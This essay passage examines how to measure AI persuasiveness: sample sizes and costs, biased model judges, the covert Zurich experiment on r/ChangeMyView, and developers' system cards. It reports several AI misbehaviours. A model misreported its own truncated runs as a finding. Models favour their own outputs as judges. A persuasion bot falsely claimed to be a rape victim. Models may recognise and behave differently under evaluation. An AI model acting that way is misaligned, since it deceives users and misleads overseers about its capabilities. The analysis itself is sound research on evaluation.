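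The accuracy check is necessary because readers don't check accuracy themselves. Across the groups of persuaders in the same experiments, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. In Anthropic's study, the most persuasive of four prompts allowed the model to make up facts and sources. A test that records only attitudes could therefore give a version a higher score for making up more facts and sources.

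### How many readers it takes

Suppose each group has n readers and their answers have a standard deviation of σ points. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of σ × √(2/n). To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the 5% significance level, d must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ² / d² ≈ 16 × σ² / d².

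The number of readers is thus about 16 times the variance, divided by the square of the difference. With a standard deviation of 20 points, and at the $2.50 a reader that Hewitt and colleagues assumed for testing advertisements, this comes to:

| True difference | Readers per group | Cost of two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 260 | $1,300 |
| 3 points | about 710 | $3,600 |
| 1 point | 6,400 | $32,000 |
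| 0.5 points | 25,600 | $128,000 |

A standard deviation of 20 points is realistic. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 1,081 conversations with coached debaters and 1,396 with models held to human length and speed. That standard deviation would give their comparison a standard error of 0.81 points, close to the 0.84 implied by their published interval. The result was a tie, but the restricted models could have been 1.6 points more persuasive than the debaters, or 1.7 points less, and the experiment would not have reliably detected either difference.

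A test needs many messages from each version of the model, not just many readers, because some messages are more persuasive than others. Suppose the true effects of a version's messages have a standard deviation of 2 points. With ten messages from each version, the chance variation in which messages were generated gives the estimated difference between versions a standard error of about 0.9 points, however many people read them. With 100 messages from each, it falls to about 0.3 points.

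The follow-up needs an even larger sample because the difference shrinks as the effects fade. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, the models' lead over humans had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5. If a 3-point advantage shrank in the same proportion, it would fall to 0.8 points, and detecting it would take about 10,000 readers per group. Only about 69% of participants in the attitude experiments answered the later survey, so researchers would have to start with more than 14,000 per group.

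Measuring persuasion costs much more than checking a proof. When a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem, a program can score them all almost for free. To detect a 1-point difference between any two of eight essays on a single topic, researchers would need 51,200 readers and $128,000. Training can use much noisier scores because it pools many of them, but researchers can't avoid the cost when they test whether the training worked.

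Because tests are expensive, developers may be tempted to run many small ones and report only the best result. If a developer tried 40 useless changes, each with a two-sided test at the 5% level, about one would look significantly better by chance. Small tests also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, since an effect usually reaches significance only when the test overestimates it. The winning change therefore needs a second test with new readers and new messages. Researchers can also register their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick whichever measure looks best afterwards.

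### Why a model can't stand in for the readers

Language models' ratings of persuasiveness have agreed poorly with real changes of opinion, though a model can rate thousands of messages for less than the price of a few human readers. On r/ChangeMyView, models did little better than chance at judging which replies had changed the poster's mind. When Anthropic tried to automate its own study by having models rate the arguments, the models' scores did not correlate well with the persuasiveness measured from people's answers.

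Some of that disagreement may come from the human data, because only three people read each argument in the study. Suppose the arguments' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and individual answers have a standard deviation of 20. Even a perfect judge's scores would then have a correlation of only about 0.17 with the average of three readers. With 100 readers per argument, the correlation would be about 0.71. Testing a model judge fairly therefore requires a large human experiment, even though the judge was meant to save that expense.

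Anthropic suggested three explanations for its result. Models may favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the practical understanding of people that the task requires. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng) provides separate evidence for the first explanation. It describes models that score their own text higher than other text when human annotators consider the two equally good.

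Newer models still favor their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks didn't involve writing persuasive messages, but a judge with this bias would be especially misleading in a contest between a model and human writers.

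A model that prefers its own text isn't necessarily biased, because the text may be better. Telling bias from a real difference in quality again requires human reactions to the same messages. Collecting more ratings reduces noise but not bias. If a judge overrates one version by 2 points, the average of a million ratings will still be off by about 2 points.

Models can make mistakes in running a test as well as in judging it. In a pilot experiment described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a persuasion test, the same error could cut off one version's messages halfway and make that version look weak.

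A model judge can still remove off-topic or incoherent drafts before people read the rest. A judge trained on people's reactions can do more, as the draft-selection result in *Levers* showed. But that result is evidence only because human participants then read the selected replies.

### A claim of "20% more persuasive"

Suppose a company announces that its new model is 20% more persuasive than its old one. The old model's 200-word messages moved readers by 6.0 points, and the new model's 400-word messages moved them by 7.2, a difference of 1.2 points.

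By the formula, detecting this reliably requires about 4,400 readers per group (16 × 20² / 1.2²). With only 1,000 per group, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.6 to 3.0 points, so the new model might be no better.

Even if the sample was large enough, the extra length could still explain the gain. In the *Levers* conversations, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. If the longer messages made ten claims instead of five, and the same figure applied to static messages, the extra claims would add 1.5 points, which is more than the whole gain. But length did not predict persuasiveness in the earlier study of static messages by 24 models. Only a further experiment can show how much of the gain, if any, came from length.

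That experiment would have both models write at both lengths. Imagine that it gives these results:

| Model | Effect at 200 words | Effect at 400 words |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 6.0 points | 7.1 points |
| New | 6.1 points | 7.2 points |

Here the length adds 1.1 points and the new model only 0.1. The company could have got almost all the improvement by asking the old model to write more. If the old model had reached only 6.1 points at 400 words while the new one reached 7.1 at 200, the improvement would be real. The researchers would still need to check whether the new model had made more claims in the same number of words. With 4,400 readers in each of the four groups, the experiment would cost about $44,000. A control group, which the company needs to calculate any percentage, would add about $11,000.

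Even a real improvement of 20% over the old model wouldn't make the new one superhuman. If the best human writers moved readers by 8 points in 200 words, the new model would still be behind them. The longer messages might also do worse outside the experiment, where nobody pays readers to finish.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Paid participants know researchers are observing them, which may change how they respond. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid this by testing models on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, they replied to posts on r/ChangeMyView from AI-powered accounts. Posters there award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The Decoder counted 1,783 comments and 137 deltas.

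The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three kinds of reply. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model used a knockout tournament to pick which one to publish.

| Reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Written from the post alone | 16.8% |
| Written with personal details inferred from the poster's history | 18.0% |
| Written by a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% |
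| Human comments, for comparison | 2.7% |

The experiment had a realistic setting but lacked several controls. The fine-tuned replies came from GPT-4o alone, while the others came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, so their lower success rate doesn't show that fine-tuning made a model less persuasive. Every reply went through the tournament, so the results don't show whether choosing among 16 candidates helped. The researchers also discarded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of the original 1,061. If being persuaded or annoyed made people more likely to delete a post, the measured success rates would be biased.

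The sample was also far too small to test personalisation. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 17%, the variance is about 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.14. Detecting the difference between 16.8% and 18.0% would take about 16,000 posts per group, but the experiment had roughly 160.

None of the posters had agreed to take part. To personalise replies, the system inferred each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. A researcher reviewed every comment to keep out harmful or unethical content, but still let through the model's claim to be a rape victim.

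The abstract cites approval from the university's ethics committee. *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* (404 Media) quotes a university spokesperson as saying that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, and that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning.

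Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal action. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the researchers decided not to publish their results and that the university promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before such experiments. The secrecy therefore harmed the science as well as the participants, because other researchers never got a full paper to examine.

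The study's realism, which Linch values, makes such evidence worth having but doesn't justify collecting it from people who haven't agreed. Researchers could recruit volunteers for a study of everyday reading, tell them that some messages are meant to change their views, but not which ones, and explain everything at the end. The volunteers would still differ from the general public, but they could refuse, withdraw and receive corrections to any false claims.

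Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent and approval from two review bodies, although they didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or a model. They published the data behind their results but only 24 example conversations. Many of the others contained personal data, and releasing conversations labelled with how much they changed someone's views could give developers the feedback they lack for training more persuasive models. Any careful test of persuasion produces such feedback.

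### What developers test now

Leading developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and risks. According to Linch, the card for OpenAI's o1 model included the company's r/ChangeMyView test, in which paid raters judged written arguments. Because the raters scored the quality of the arguments, the test doesn't measure whether the arguments changed anyone's opinion, which matters most.

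Persuasion is less prominent in accounts of the newest cards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's risk ratings of its November 2026 models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's discussion of Anthropic's risk evaluations concentrates on biological threats and autonomy. Either company may still measure persuasion without giving it a separate risk threshold, but outsiders can't tell whether a new training method has made a model more persuasive unless results from human readers are published.

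The newest models might recognise a persuasion test and argue less forcefully or more honestly than they do in ordinary use, a problem older tests didn't have to consider. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. Researchers could check for this effect by hiding the signs of a test from the model in half of the conversations, while still telling the human participants that they are in a study.
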